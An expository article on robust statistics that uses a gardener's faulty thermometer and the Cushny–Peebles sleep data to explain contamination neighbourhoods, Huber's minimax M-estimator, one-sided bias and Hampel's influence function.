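# Robust prediction when the data are contaminated or the distribution shifts: from Huber's neighbourhoods to decisions

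## Clean data, training data and the distribution that matters

Robust statistics is the study of estimates and predictions that stay accurate when the data come from a distribution close to, but not the same as, the one of interest. (A distribution lists the possible outcomes with their probabilities.) The error guarantee of a standard method holds if the data follow the distribution it assumes. Real data rarely do, because instruments fail and next year's weather differs from last year's. A robust method is therefore designed to give tolerable results for every distribution in a set around the assumed one. Researchers in operations and machine learning work on a related problem, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). They look for the decision, such as how much stock to order, that has the lowest expected loss under the least favourable distribution in the set.

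### Three distributions and one thermometer

Suppose a gardener wants a single number to forecast the noon temperature on every day of next June, and has several years of June readings from a thermometer on the garden wall. The *clean distribution* is the one the readings would follow if the thermometer never erred. Assume it is normal (bell-shaped), with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 3 °C. The *training distribution* is the one the recorded readings actually follow, errors included. The *target distribution* is the distribution of the temperatures the gardener will check the forecast against. In a textbook exercise, all three are the same.

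*Contamination* is a difference between the training distribution and the clean one, when the target is still the clean one. The gardener has this problem if a faulty thermometer produced the readings in the notebook. *Shift* is a difference between the training distribution and the target. It occurs if the thermometer is sound but the gardener moves to a colder valley and uses the old readings to forecast there. Vepakomma makes the same division for machine learning in *Robustness in train and test time*. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that the two cases call for opposite attitudes. Contamination has already happened when the statistician makes a decision, so they can hope to find and undo some of it, whereas a shift comes after the decision, so it is sensible to be pessimistic.

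Blanchet and colleagues also identify a separate gap that exists even with a perfect thermometer and an unchanged garden. Ninety readings are only a sample, and a forecast can fit their random variation too closely. More readings shrink this gap, but Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) point out in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* that contamination typically leaves some error however large the sample grows.

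Whether a fault matters depends on the target. If the gardener has bet a neighbour on what the wall thermometer will show, a thermometer that always reads half a degree high does no harm, because the target distribution includes the same half-degree error.

### From estimating to predicting

The field began with a problem of estimation, not forecasting. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992), Huber asked how to estimate the centre of a normal distribution from contaminated measurements. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits that paper with the first encompassing mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to be approximately valid.

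The bridge from estimation to prediction is the idea of a loss, a number that measures how bad a forecast turned out to be. The *expected loss* is its average over the target distribution. With squared error as the loss, a constant forecast $c$ for a temperature $X$ with mean $\mu$ has expected loss

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-c)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(X) + (\mu - c)^2 .$$

The gardener can do nothing about the variance. The second term vanishes when $c=\mu$, so the best constant forecast is the mean, and estimating the mean well is the same job as forecasting well. (Under absolute error the best constant would be the median instead.)

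Two faults serve as test cases from here on. With the *false 60s*, the display shows 60 on a random 5% of days and the true temperature on the rest. With the *offset*, every reading is half a degree too high. As the notebook grows, the average reading approaches 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 22 under the false 60s and 20.5 under the offset. Measured against true temperatures, the expected loss is 9 for a forecast of 20, 9.25 for 20.5 and 13 for 22. If the faulty display had shown 1,000 instead of 60, the average would have approached 69.

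The *worst case* of a forecast over a set of distributions is its largest expected loss under any of them, and the *minimax* choice is the forecast whose worst case is smallest. Suppose the gardener has a sound thermometer but cannot tell whether next June will be an ordinary one or a hot one with mean 23 and the same spread. A forecast of 20 has expected loss 9 in the ordinary June and 18 in the hot one. A forecast of 21.5 has expected loss 11.25 in both, and no other constant has a lower worst case. In an ordinary June, its expected loss is 2.25 higher than that of a forecast of 20. Minimax does not use the probability of a hot June, so it suits someone who cannot estimate that probability but discards information if they can.

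When the training data are contaminated, the gardener chooses a rule that turns readings into a forecast. The rule is judged by its worst loss over every clean distribution the gardener thinks possible and every training distribution near it, with the loss measured on the clean one. Zhu and colleagues stress that this only makes sense if the gardener rules out some clean distributions beforehand, because moving a tiny share of probability far enough away can change the mean by any amount. If the gardener allowed for a real climate in which noon reaches 60 degrees on one day in twenty, no rule could tell that climate from a broken display that gave the same readings.

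### What "close" can mean

A *neighbourhood* is the set of distributions considered possible around a reference distribution, and its *radius* is the number that sets its size. Some fields call the neighbourhood an ambiguity set, an uncertainty set or a credal set. The reference is usually the clean distribution in contamination problems, and the training distribution or the sample in shift problems. Below, $P$ is the reference and $Q$ is any member of the neighbourhood.

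*Huber contamination* is the set of mixtures

$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon H .$$

A reading comes from $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise from $H$, which can be any distribution. The share $\varepsilon$ is the radius. The false 60s fit this model exactly, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and an $H$ that always yields 60. The number of bad readings is random. A hundred readings contain five on average, but could easily contain two or eight. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) therefore defines a variant that caps the number at $\varepsilon n$ out of $n$. In a harsher model, which Blanchet and colleagues call adaptive contamination, an opponent inspects the clean sample and then replaces up to $\varepsilon n$ readings of their choosing.

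Huber's mixture can add probability anywhere, but it cannot remove more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of any event's probability. The offset raises every reading by half a degree, which makes very cold readings rarer. At 0 °C the density of the offset readings is about a third of the clean density, and at lower temperatures the ratio falls towards zero. No $\varepsilon$ below 1 therefore allows the offset, even though it is by any ordinary standard the milder fault.

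*Total variation distance* treats adding and removing alike:

$$\mathrm{TV}(Q,P) = \sup_A |Q(A)-P(A)| \le r .$$

In a total variation neighbourhood of radius $r$, no event's probability may change by more than $r$. If a thermometer fails to record the coldest 5% of days, the distribution of recorded temperatures is within 0.05 of the true one in total variation, but outside every Huber neighbourhood of it with $\varepsilon$ below 1. The two kinds of neighbourhood are still closely related. *Box-constrained monotone $L_\infty$-approximations to Lipschitz regularizations, with applications to robust testing* (2019) states that two distributions are within $\alpha$ of each other in total variation exactly when both are Huber contaminations, with share $\alpha$, of some common third distribution. This third distribution can be the part that the two share, rescaled to total probability one, because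 each of them is a mixture of that part and a remainder of its own.

*Kolmogorov distance* looks only at events of the form "the reading is at most $x$". Writing $F_Q(x)$ and $F_P(x)$ for the probabilities of such an event, the neighbourhood is

$$\sup_x |F_Q(x)-F_P(x)| \le r .$$

*A Note on Huber's Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1972) uses this set around the standard normal distribution, but includes only the symmetric distributions in it. Kolmogorov distance checks fewer events than total variation, so it is never larger and can be far smaller. Suppose true temperatures came only in whole degrees. Every offset reading would then end in .5, which is impossible under the clean distribution, so the total variation distance would be 1, the maximum. The Kolmogorov distance would be about 0.13, the probability of the most common temperature.

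The difference between the two distances also matters for samples. A finite set of readings is always at total variation distance 1 from a continuous distribution, because that distribution gives probability zero to any finite list of values. The Kolmogorov distance shrinks as the number of readings grows. By a bound that Zhu and colleagues give, 1,000 uncontaminated readings lie within a Kolmogorov distance of about 0.043 of the clean distribution with probability at least 95%.

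*Lévy neighbourhoods* add a sideways allowance. In the form that Collins and Wiens (1989), in *Minimax Properties of $M-, R-$ and $L$-Estimators of Location in Levy Neighbourhoods*, use, the condition is

$$F_P(x-\delta)-\varepsilon \;\le\; F_Q(x) \;\le\; F_P(x+\delta)+\varepsilon \quad\text{for all } x .$$

The radius $\varepsilon$ bounds the share of probability that may move anywhere, and the radius $\delta$ bounds how far the rest may move. The false readings of 60 require $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0$, while the offset requires $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=0.5$. Setting $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.5$ covers a thermometer with both faults.

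*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares likelihoods:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\right] \le r ,$$

the average, over outcomes from $Q$, of the log of how much likelier $Q$ makes them than $P$ does. It belongs to a family, the $\phi$-divergences, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey at length. As long as $Q$ puts no probability on outcomes that $P$ rules out, each has the form $\mathbb{E}_P[\phi(dQ/dP)]$ for a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$. Setting $\phi(s)=s\log s-s+1$ gives KL, $(s-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence, and $\tfrac12|s-1|$ gives total variation again. KL and chi-squared jump to infinity as soon as $Q$ allows something that $P$ excludes. A clean normal distribution gives probability zero to a reading of exactly 60, so the false 60s lie outside every KL ball around it.

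KL is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. For the false 60s, $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ is $-\log 0.95$, or about 0.051. A modest KL ball around the faulty training distribution therefore contains the clean one, though no KL ball around the clean distribution contains the faulty one. If the ball is instead centred on the sample in the gardener's notebook, it contains only reweighted versions of that sample, so a temperature the gardener never recorded has probability zero in all of them.

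*Wasserstein distance* measures how far probability has to travel. Kuhn and colleagues explain it with two piles of sand: the distance is the least cost of reshaping one pile into the other, when moving a unit of sand costs as much as the distance it covers. In symbols,

$$W_1(Q,P)=\inf \mathbb{E}\,|X-Y| \le r ,$$

where the infimum runs over all ways of pairing a temperature $X$ from $Q$ with a temperature $Y$ from $P$. The radius is in degrees. The offset is at distance 0.5. Under the false 60s, 5% of the probability travels 40 degrees on average, which makes 2.

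*Sets fixed by mean and variance* involve no distance at all:

$$\{\,Q:\ \mathbb{E}_Q[X]=\mu,\ \mathrm{Var}_Q(X)=\sigma^2\,\} .$$

Sets defined by a mean and standard deviation exclude both faults, since both change the mean, but they include distributions that look nothing like the gardener's June. For example, a climate with exactly 20 degrees on 99% of days, and −10 or 50 with equal chance on the rest, has mean 20 and standard deviation 3. Kuhn and colleagues describe a version due to Delage and Ye that allows some error in both quantities. Blanchet and colleagues object that even when the allowed errors are close to zero, this set still contains distributions far from the reference, whereas a ball defined by a distance contains only distributions close to its centre when the radius is small.

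The smallest radius at which each neighbourhood of the clean distribution contains each fault works out as follows.

| Neighbourhood of the clean distribution | False 60s on 5% of days | Half-degree offset |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | 0.05 | none below 1 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.066 |
| Kolmogorov | 0.05 | 0.066 |
| Lévy | ε = 0.05, δ = 0 | ε = 0, δ = 0.5 |
| KL(Q, P) | infinite | 0.014 |
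| Chi-squared | infinite | 0.028 |
| Wasserstein | 2 degrees | 0.5 degrees |
| Exact mean and variance | outside (mean 22, variance 84.6) | outside (mean 20.5, variance 9) |

The offset's total variation, Kolmogorov and KL figures are small largely because June noon temperatures vary by several degrees, so a shift of half a degree changes their distribution little. If the same thermometer hung in a water bath that stayed at 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.1, the offset would measure 0.99 in total variation and 12.5 in KL, but its Wasserstein distance would still be 0.5. Zhu and colleagues use both kinds of set because total variation suits a small share of readings that may be wildly wrong, and Wasserstein suits readings that may all be slightly wrong. A Wasserstein ball large enough to include the false readings of 60 also includes a thermometer that reads two degrees high every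 day. If the false readings were 1,000 instead, the radius would have to be 49 degrees.

One can always enlarge the radius until the set contains the feared error, but the guarantee weakens as the set grows. Vepakomma gives the example of photographs of dogs in a forest and dogs on a road. The two collections are very far apart in total variation or Wasserstein distance because so many unimportant pixels differ, and a bound on a classifier's error that must hold for every distribution within that distance allows almost any error.

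## Estimating one quantity from contaminated measurements

A reading of 60 °C in a garden is easy to spot. John Tukey, whose research at Princeton started much of the modern subject, was more worried about errors that nobody would notice. In 1960 he compared the usual estimates on data that come mostly from one normal distribution and occasionally from a second, with the same mean and three times the standard deviation:

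$$F=(1-\varepsilon)\,N(0,1)+\varepsilon\,N(0,9).$$

This is Huber contamination with one particular $H$. Only about a third of the readings from the wider component fall more than three ordinary standard deviations from the centre, so most of the contamination looks like ordinary data. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, notes that others had used such mixtures before, including the astronomer Simon Newcomb in 1886. He credits Tukey with recognising how badly departures too small to detect can degrade standard procedures.

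The large-sample variance of an estimate is its variance multiplied by the number of readings $n$, in the limit of large $n$. For the mean it equals the variance of one reading, $(1-\varepsilon)+9\varepsilon=1+8\varepsilon$. For the median it is $1/(4f(0)^2)$, where $f(0)$ is the density at the centre, and for Tukey's mixture this works out as

$$\frac{\pi/2}{(1-2\varepsilon/3)^2}.$$

On clean data the mean is clearly better, with a figure of 1 against 1.57 for the median. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ the figures are 1.40 for the mean and 1.68 for the median, and at $\varepsilon=0.10$ both are 1.80. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, says the mean is already worse than the median at 10% contamination, though by these formulas it becomes worse only slightly above 10%. He puts the mean's efficiency at 10% contamination at about 70%, so the best possible estimate would need only about 70% as many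 readings for the same accuracy.

Estimates of spread are far more fragile. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had preferred the mean deviation (the average absolute distance from the mean) to the standard deviation, and R. A. Fisher had answered that the mean deviation is only 88% efficient when the data are normal. As Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, recounts, Tukey reopened the matter by asking what happens to that 88% as one mixes in a little of the wider distribution. To compare the two measures fairly, divide the large-sample variance of each by the square of what it estimates. This gives

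$$\frac14\left(\frac{3(1+80\varepsilon)}{(1+8\varepsilon)^2}-1\right)\ \text{for the standard deviation,}\qquad \frac{\pi(1+8\varepsilon)}{2(1+2\varepsilon)^2}-1\ \text{for the mean deviation.}$$

The 80 comes from fourth powers, to which a reading with three times the spread contributes 81 times as much as an ordinary one. The two expressions are equal at $\varepsilon\approx0.0018$, so fewer than two such readings in a thousand are enough to reverse Fisher's ranking. Hampel gives the same 0.18% and attributes it to a correction by Huber. Stigler (2010) gives 0.8%, but at that share the standard deviation already needs about 35% more data than the mean deviation.

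### A different function of the errors

Tukey had compared particular estimates on a particular mixture. Huber's 1964 paper asked for the best estimate against every symmetric $H$ at once. Let the clean distribution be normal with unknown centre and standard deviation 1. The mean is the number $T$ that minimises the sum of squared errors $\sum(x_i-T)^2$, and Huber considered what happens if one minimises

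$$\sum_i\rho(x_i-T)$$

for some other function $\rho$. These are the *M-estimators*. With $\rho(t)=|t|$ the result is the median. Setting the derivative to zero turns the definition into an equation, $\sum\psi(x_i-T)=0$ with $\psi=\rho'$, and $\psi(t)$ is the pull that a reading at distance $t$ exerts on the estimate.

The variance follows from a short expansion. Put the true centre at 0. In a large sample $T$ is small, so $\psi(x_i-T)\approx\psi(x_i)-T\psi'(x_i)$, and the equation gives

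$$T\approx\frac{\sum\psi(x_i)}{\sum\psi'(x_i)}.$$

If $F$ is symmetric and $\psi$ is odd, the numerator averages to zero, and the large-sample variance is

$$V(\psi,F)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_F[\psi^2]}{(\mathbb{E}_F[\psi'])^2}.$$

*Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) gives the conditions under which this is exact. For the mean, $\psi(t)=t$ and $V$ is the variance of $F$, which has no upper limit when $H$ is arbitrary. If $\psi$ is bounded and does not decrease as $t$ grows, $V$ has a finite maximum over the neighbourhood. The remaining task is to find the $\psi$ that minimizes this maximum.

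### The hardest distribution in the set

It is easier to turn the problem round and suppose that an opponent must choose $F$ first. Let $F$ have density $f$. Integration by parts gives $\mathbb{E}_F[\psi']=\mathbb{E}_F[\psi\cdot(-f'/f)]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$V(\psi,F)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{I(F)},\qquad I(F)=\int\left(\frac{f'}{f}\right)^2 f\,dt .$$

$I(F)$ is the *Fisher information*, which measures how much information about the centre a reading from $F$ contains. Equality holds when $\psi=-f'/f$. $T$ is then the maximum likelihood estimate for $F$, which is the centre that gives the observed readings the highest probability density. An opponent who moves first should therefore pick the member of the set with the least Fisher information.

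What does that member look like? The opponent controls only $\varepsilon H$, so $f$ can never fall below $(1-\varepsilon)\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density (and $\Phi$, below, its cumulative probability). Wherever $f$ lies strictly above this floor, the opponent is free to reshape it. Writing $u=\sqrt f$ turns the information into $4\int u'^2$. Minimising this for a given amount of probability $\int u^2$ requires $u''$ to be proportional to $u$, and the solutions that die away are exponentials. The least favourable density therefore has a normal centre and exponential tails:

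$$f_0(t)=\begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(t), & |t|\le k\\[2pt](1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(k)\,e^{-k(|t|-k)}, & |t|>k.\end{cases}$$

The pieces join smoothly at $k$, because there the logarithm of the normal density has slope $-k$. On that logarithmic scale the tail is the tangent line at $k$ and the normal density bends away beneath it, so $f_0$ respects the floor. The total probability must be 1, which ties $k$ to $\varepsilon$:

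$$\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k}-2\Phi(-k)=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The worst contamination begins at $k$, which for $\varepsilon=0.05$ is only 1.4 standard deviations from the centre. Good and bad readings therefore overlap, and under $f_0$ only 80% of the information in clean data remains. Enormous outliers would do less harm, because a statistician who knew that the bad 5% were scattered over thousands of degrees could set those readings aside and keep nearly 95% of the information.

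For $f_0$ the function $-f_0'/f_0$ is $\psi_0(t)=t$ between $-k$ and $k$, and stays at $\pm k$ outside. The corresponding $\rho$ is now called the *Huber loss*:

$$\rho(t)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12t^2, & |t|\le k\\[2pt] k|t|-\tfrac12k^2, & |t|>k.\end{cases}$$

It treats small errors as the mean does and large ones as the median does.

So far $\psi_0$ is only the best reply to one opponent. Would another $H$ do more damage to it? For any symmetric $H$, the numerator of $V(\psi_0,F)$ is at most $(1-\varepsilon)\mathbb{E}_\Phi[\psi_0^2]+\varepsilon k^2$, since $\psi_0^2$ never exceeds $k^2$. The square root of the denominator is at least $(1-\varepsilon)(2\Phi(k)-1)$, since contamination can only add to the share of readings inside $\pm k$. Both bounds become equalities when all the contamination lies outside $\pm k$, as it does under $f_0$. Hence

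$$V(\psi_0,F)\ \le\ V(\psi_0,F_0)\ \le\ V(\psi,F_0)$$

for every $F$ in the set and every $\psi$. This is a *saddle point*: neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The maximum likelihood estimate for the least favourable distribution is therefore minimax, and its worst-case variance is

$$\frac{1}{I(F_0)}=\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)(2\Phi(k)-1)} .$$

Huber proved the same for any convex set of symmetric distributions (one that contains every mixture of its members) that has a member $F_0$ with least information. This holds because the reciprocal $1/V(\psi_0,F)$ is a convex function of $F$ that touches $I(F)$ from below at $F_0$, with the same slope there. Since $I$ is smallest at $F_0$, the reciprocal is too, so $V(\psi_0,F)$ is largest there.

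Solving the equation for $k$ at several shares gives the following values. The last column is $(\pi/2)/(1-\varepsilon)^2$, the median's worst case over the same set.

| Share ε | k | Worst-case variance, Huber loss | Variance on clean data, Huber loss | Worst-case variance, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.95 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.60 |
| 0.02 | 1.72 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.64 |
| 0.05 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.05 | 1.74 |
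| 0.10 | 1.14 | 1.49 | 1.08 | 1.94 |
| 0.20 | 0.86 | 2.05 | 1.14 | 2.45 |

Protecting against 5% contamination raises the variance by about 5% if the data turn out to be clean. On Tukey's mixture, which is not the worst case, the estimate's variance is below its guaranteed maximum. It is 1.17 at $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 1.31 at $\varepsilon=0.10$, compared with 1.40 and 1.80 for the mean.

### Ten readings

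Suppose the gardener's notebook holds ten June temperatures in °C: 15, 17, 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 24 and a false 60. Their mean is 23.6 °C. For 10% contamination, $k=1.14$, so with a standard deviation of 3 °C the limit on any reading's pull is $1.14 \times 3 = 3.42$ °C.

One way to compute the estimate is to start from the median, 20, and move every reading more than 3.42 degrees away to exactly that distance. The 15 becomes 16.58, while the 24 and the 60 both become 23.42. The average of the altered list is 20.04. Repeating the step with limits around 20.04 gives 20.05, and the process settles at 20.06. The estimate would be the same if the display had shown 1,000 instead of 60.

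Without the false reading, the same calculation gives 19.57, so that one value still raises the estimate by half a degree.

### Scale, share and the shape of the neighbourhood

The calculation used a standard deviation that the gardener already knew. The reading of 60 inflates the ordinary standard deviation of the ten readings to 13, and using that value would make the limit almost 15 degrees and the estimate 21.2. A robust measure of spread avoids this. One such measure is the median deviation, the median distance of the readings from their own median, which Hampel describes as the counterpart of the median for scale. Here it is 2. Multiplying it by the usual 1.483, so that it matches the standard deviation for normal data, gives 2.97 and an estimate of 20.05. The minimax proof does not carry over automatically, because the spread is now estimated too. According to the course notes *Optimally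 Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)*, Li and Zamar solved the minimax problem with estimated spread only in 1991.

Choosing $k$ also requires a value for $\varepsilon$. Hampel collected reported rates of gross error: about 10% in engineering data, 8–12% in a spot check of a clinic's records, and 5% certain plus 2% suspected in routine seismogram readings. He considered 5–10% typical. The estimate is not very sensitive to the value of $\varepsilon$. If the gardener picks $k=1.40$ for a 5% share and the true share is 10%, the worst-case variance is 1.51, compared with the best attainable value of 1.49. The opposite mistake increases the worst-case variance by a similarly small amount.

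Changing the neighbourhood changes the estimate. With Kolmogorov distance, the opponent can take probability out of the centre alone and leave a band on either side untouched. Loh gives the resulting least favourable density, which is a squared cosine near zero, normal in the band and exponential in the tails. The best $\psi$ gives readings close to the centre slightly less pull than the Huber loss would. Huber's solution covered only radii up to about 0.03, and *A Note on Huber's Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* extended it to larger radii.

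The restriction to symmetric contamination is much harder to defend. It ensures that every M-estimator with an odd, increasing $\psi$ settles on the right centre, so only the variance is left to worry about. The false 60s all lie on one side. *Optimally Bounding the GES* is blunt about the practical limits of the assumption and calls Huber's problem "just a nice mathematical elaboration". Its preferred justification for the Huber loss comes from Hampel's doctoral thesis, which asked for the lowest variance on clean data subject to a limit on how strongly a small share of bad readings, symmetric or not, can move the estimate (the peak of the *influence function*). The answer is the same family of functions $\psi_0$. The notes show why, by writing the worst-case variance of any M-estimator with an increasing $\psi$ as

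$$\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}V(\psi,\Phi)+\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)^2}\gamma^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is that peak. Huber's criterion therefore already contained a penalty on $\gamma$. This rescues the shape of the loss, but the right value of $k$ for one-sided errors remains open.

### Errors that all fall on one side

The median shows what one-sided contamination does. Let a share $\varepsilon$ of the readings lie far above everything else. Half of all readings must fall below the median $b$, and only clean ones can, so

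$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(b)=\tfrac12,\qquad b_0=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right).$$

No other placement of the bad readings moves the median further. The bias $b_0$ is 0.066 standard deviations at $\varepsilon=0.05$, 0.140 at 0.10 and 0.319 at 0.20. The gardener's median therefore approaches 20.2 °C as the readings accumulate with the false readings of 60 °C among them, while the mean approaches 22 °C. Forecasting true temperatures with 20.2 °C gives an expected loss of 9.04, compared with 9 for the true mean.

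Could a cleverer estimate remove the last 0.2 degrees, given enough data? Huber proved that none can, and Loh's slides set out the argument. It comes down to one ambiguous distribution. In standard units, take the density

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(x-b_0), & x\ge0\\(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(x+b_0), & x<0.\end{cases}$$

Its total probability is $2(1-\varepsilon)\Phi(b_0)=1$. It lies nowhere below $(1-\varepsilon)\varphi(x-b_0)$, so it could be a clean normal distribution centred at $+b_0$ with contamination on the left. It lies nowhere below $(1-\varepsilon)\varphi(x+b_0)$ either, so it could equally be one centred at $-b_0$ with contamination on the right. Even someone with infinitely many readings from $g$ could not tell which. Whatever single number they report, it is at least $b_0$ away from one of the two centres. The median never does worse than this, so in large samples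 it has the smallest possible worst-case bias. (In hundreds of dimensions, controlling the corresponding error takes much more than a median of each coordinate.)

On clean data, however, the median's variance is 57% above the mean's. Martin and Zamar (1991), in *Efficiency Constrained Bias Robust Estimation of Location*, looked for the M-estimator with the smallest worst-case bias among those with a required efficiency on clean data. The best $\psi$ is almost exactly Huber's. They calculated that accepting a worst-case bias 10% above the median's raises efficiency from 64% to between 85% and 90%, which seems worthwhile in a small sample.

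In a large sample, the median may have a lower mean squared error than the Huber loss. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance divided by $n$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and all the bad readings far above the rest, the Huber loss with $k=1.40$ has a bias of 0.088 and a large-sample variance of 1.27, while the median has a bias of 0.066 and a large-sample variance of 1.75. The Huber loss therefore has the lower mean squared error up to about 140 readings, and the median has the lower one beyond that.

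Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, made the comparison manageable by letting the asymmetric part of the contamination shrink as the sample grows, so that bias and standard error stay in proportion. He obtained a minimax result like Huber's for mean squared error. In the gardener's case, though, the share of readings spoiled by a broken display would not shrink as more readings were taken.

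Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, kept the share of contaminated readings fixed. They first simulated the confidence intervals that users of the Huber loss would normally report, with $k=1.345$ and a nominal coverage of 95%. Each figure below is the percentage of 10,000 intervals that contained the true centre when the contaminated readings all equalled 4 times the clean standard deviation.

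| Share ε | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92 | 92 | 88 | 82 |
| 0.10 | 91 | 84 | 67 | 39 |
| 0.15 | 88 | 72 | 35 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 82 | 45 | 8 | 0 |

Coverage falls as data accumulate because the intervals shrink around a centre that is slightly wrong. With 10% contamination, their average length drops from 1.05 at 20 readings to 0.35 at 200, while the bias does not change.

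As a remedy, Fraiman and colleagues judged each $\psi$ by a function that increases with both bias and variance, taking its worst value over the full neighbourhood with arbitrary $H$. The mean squared error is one such function. They studied another in detail, the distance from the truth within which the estimate falls with a given probability. Choosing $\psi$ to minimise the worst value of this distance gives the shortest interval centred on an M-estimate whose coverage holds, in large samples, for every distribution in the neighbourhood.

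The best $\psi$ is again practically indistinguishable from Huber's, but now $k$ depends on the sample size $n$. For 95% intervals and 5% contamination, $k$ falls from 1.16 with 20 readings to 0.84 with 100 and 0.55 with 500. With 10% contamination, the values are 0.79, 0.53 and 0.34. A smaller $k$ reduces bias but raises variance, and variance matters less as $n$ grows, so the estimate moves towards the median.

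The intervals account for the floor. With 500 readings and a 5% contamination share, the half-width is 0.157 standard deviations, compared with 0.088 for a textbook interval that assumes clean data. Leaving the spread unknown barely lengthens the intervals, raising the half-width at 20 readings from 0.519 to 0.521. For the unknown-spread case, Fraiman and colleagues considered only contamination concentrated at a single point, which they conjecture is the worst kind.

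They also tried the method on data in which nothing looks wrong. Each set had 180 measurements from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and 20 more packed closely around 12, well inside the range of the good ones. Over 1,000 such sets, the ordinary interval based on the mean contained 10 in only 38% of them. Rejecting outliers first lowered this to 34%. The robust interval that allows for 10% contamination contained 10 in 97% of the sets, and the one that allows for 5% did so in 83%. A wrong guess at $\varepsilon$ can therefore affect the interval considerably, even though it hardly changes the variance of the estimate.

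## How far bad observations can move an estimate

To use Huber's minimax estimate, one must first choose a contaminated share $\varepsilon$. Frank Hampel, who started from Huber's paper in his 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, asked how much one bad observation moves an estimate and how many bad observations it takes to make the estimate worthless. Neither question requires choosing $\varepsilon$.

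In 1973 he returned to a set of numbers that most statisticians had met as students. The pharmacologist Arthur Cushny and his colleague A. R. Peebles had published a trial of sleeping drugs in 1905, with patients of an asylum in Kalamazoo, Michigan. "Student", the brewery scientist W. S. Gosset, used ten of the results in 1908 to illustrate what became the t-test, and R. A. Fisher copied them into his textbook. Hampel complains that numerous later books printed them as an example of normally distributed data. Each number is the extra sleep, in hours, that a patient had on one drug compared with another. From the largest down, they are

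$$4.6,\ 2.4,\ 1.8,\ 1.4,\ 1.3,\ 1.3,\ 1.2,\ 1.0,\ 0.8,\ 0.0 .$$

The mean is 1.58 and the median 1.30. The *10% trimmed mean* deletes the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the values (here 0.0 and 4.6) and averages the rest, which gives 1.40. For a Huber estimate, take $k=1.5$ and base the spread on the median deviation. That deviation is 0.4, which rescales to 0.59, so no patient's pull may exceed $1.5\times0.59=0.89$ hours. Three patients reach the limit, one below the centre and two above. The other seven values add up to 8.8, so the estimate $T$ solves

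$$(8.8-7T)-0.89+0.89+0.89=0,$$

and $T=1.38$.

The table shows what happens when the largest value, 4.6, is replaced by 46 (a slipped decimal point) or −4.6 (a wrong sign). It also includes a replacement by an unremarkable 2.0 for comparison.

| Estimate | 4.6, as recorded | 2.0 instead | 46 instead | −4.6 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.58 | 1.32 | 5.72 | 0.66 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
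| Huber, k = 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| Median | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.25 |

A person reading the list would notice that 46 hours of sleep in one night is impossible. But Hampel was already worried in 1973 that computers were processing more and more data that no competent statistician had looked at.

The recorded 4.6 affects the precision of the mean as well as its value. Hampel's 95% confidence interval is 0.70 to 2.46 using the mean, and about half as long, 0.87 to 1.79, using the 20% trimmed mean. The large value inflates the standard deviation so much that deleting it raises the t-statistic from 4.06 to 5.66. Removing the patient with the largest difference in favour of the second drug therefore strengthens the evidence that the second drug works better. There was little doubt that the drugs differ, but the size of the difference is less certain. Hampel estimates 1.3 hours,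 whereas the mean suggests 1.6.

### The influence of one observation

Let $T(F)$ be the value an estimate approaches as readings from a distribution $F$ accumulate. Mix in a small share $\varepsilon$ of readings that all equal $x$, and write $\delta_x$ for the distribution that always yields $x$. The *influence function* is the rate at which the estimate starts to move:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

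This is Huber contamination with all the bad readings at one point. Adding one reading at $x$ to a sample of $n$ moves the estimate by roughly $\mathrm{IF}(x)/n$, where $\mathrm{IF}$ is the influence function. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes this function as essentially the first derivative of the estimate.

For the mean, the mixture has mean $(1-\varepsilon)\mu+\varepsilon x$, so $\mathrm{IF}(x)=x-\mu$, which grows without limit. An M-estimator solves

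$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_F[\psi(X-T)]+\varepsilon\,\psi(x-T)=0,$$

and differentiating at $\varepsilon=0$ gives

$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\frac{\psi(x-T)}{\mathbb{E}_F[\psi'(X-T)]}.$$

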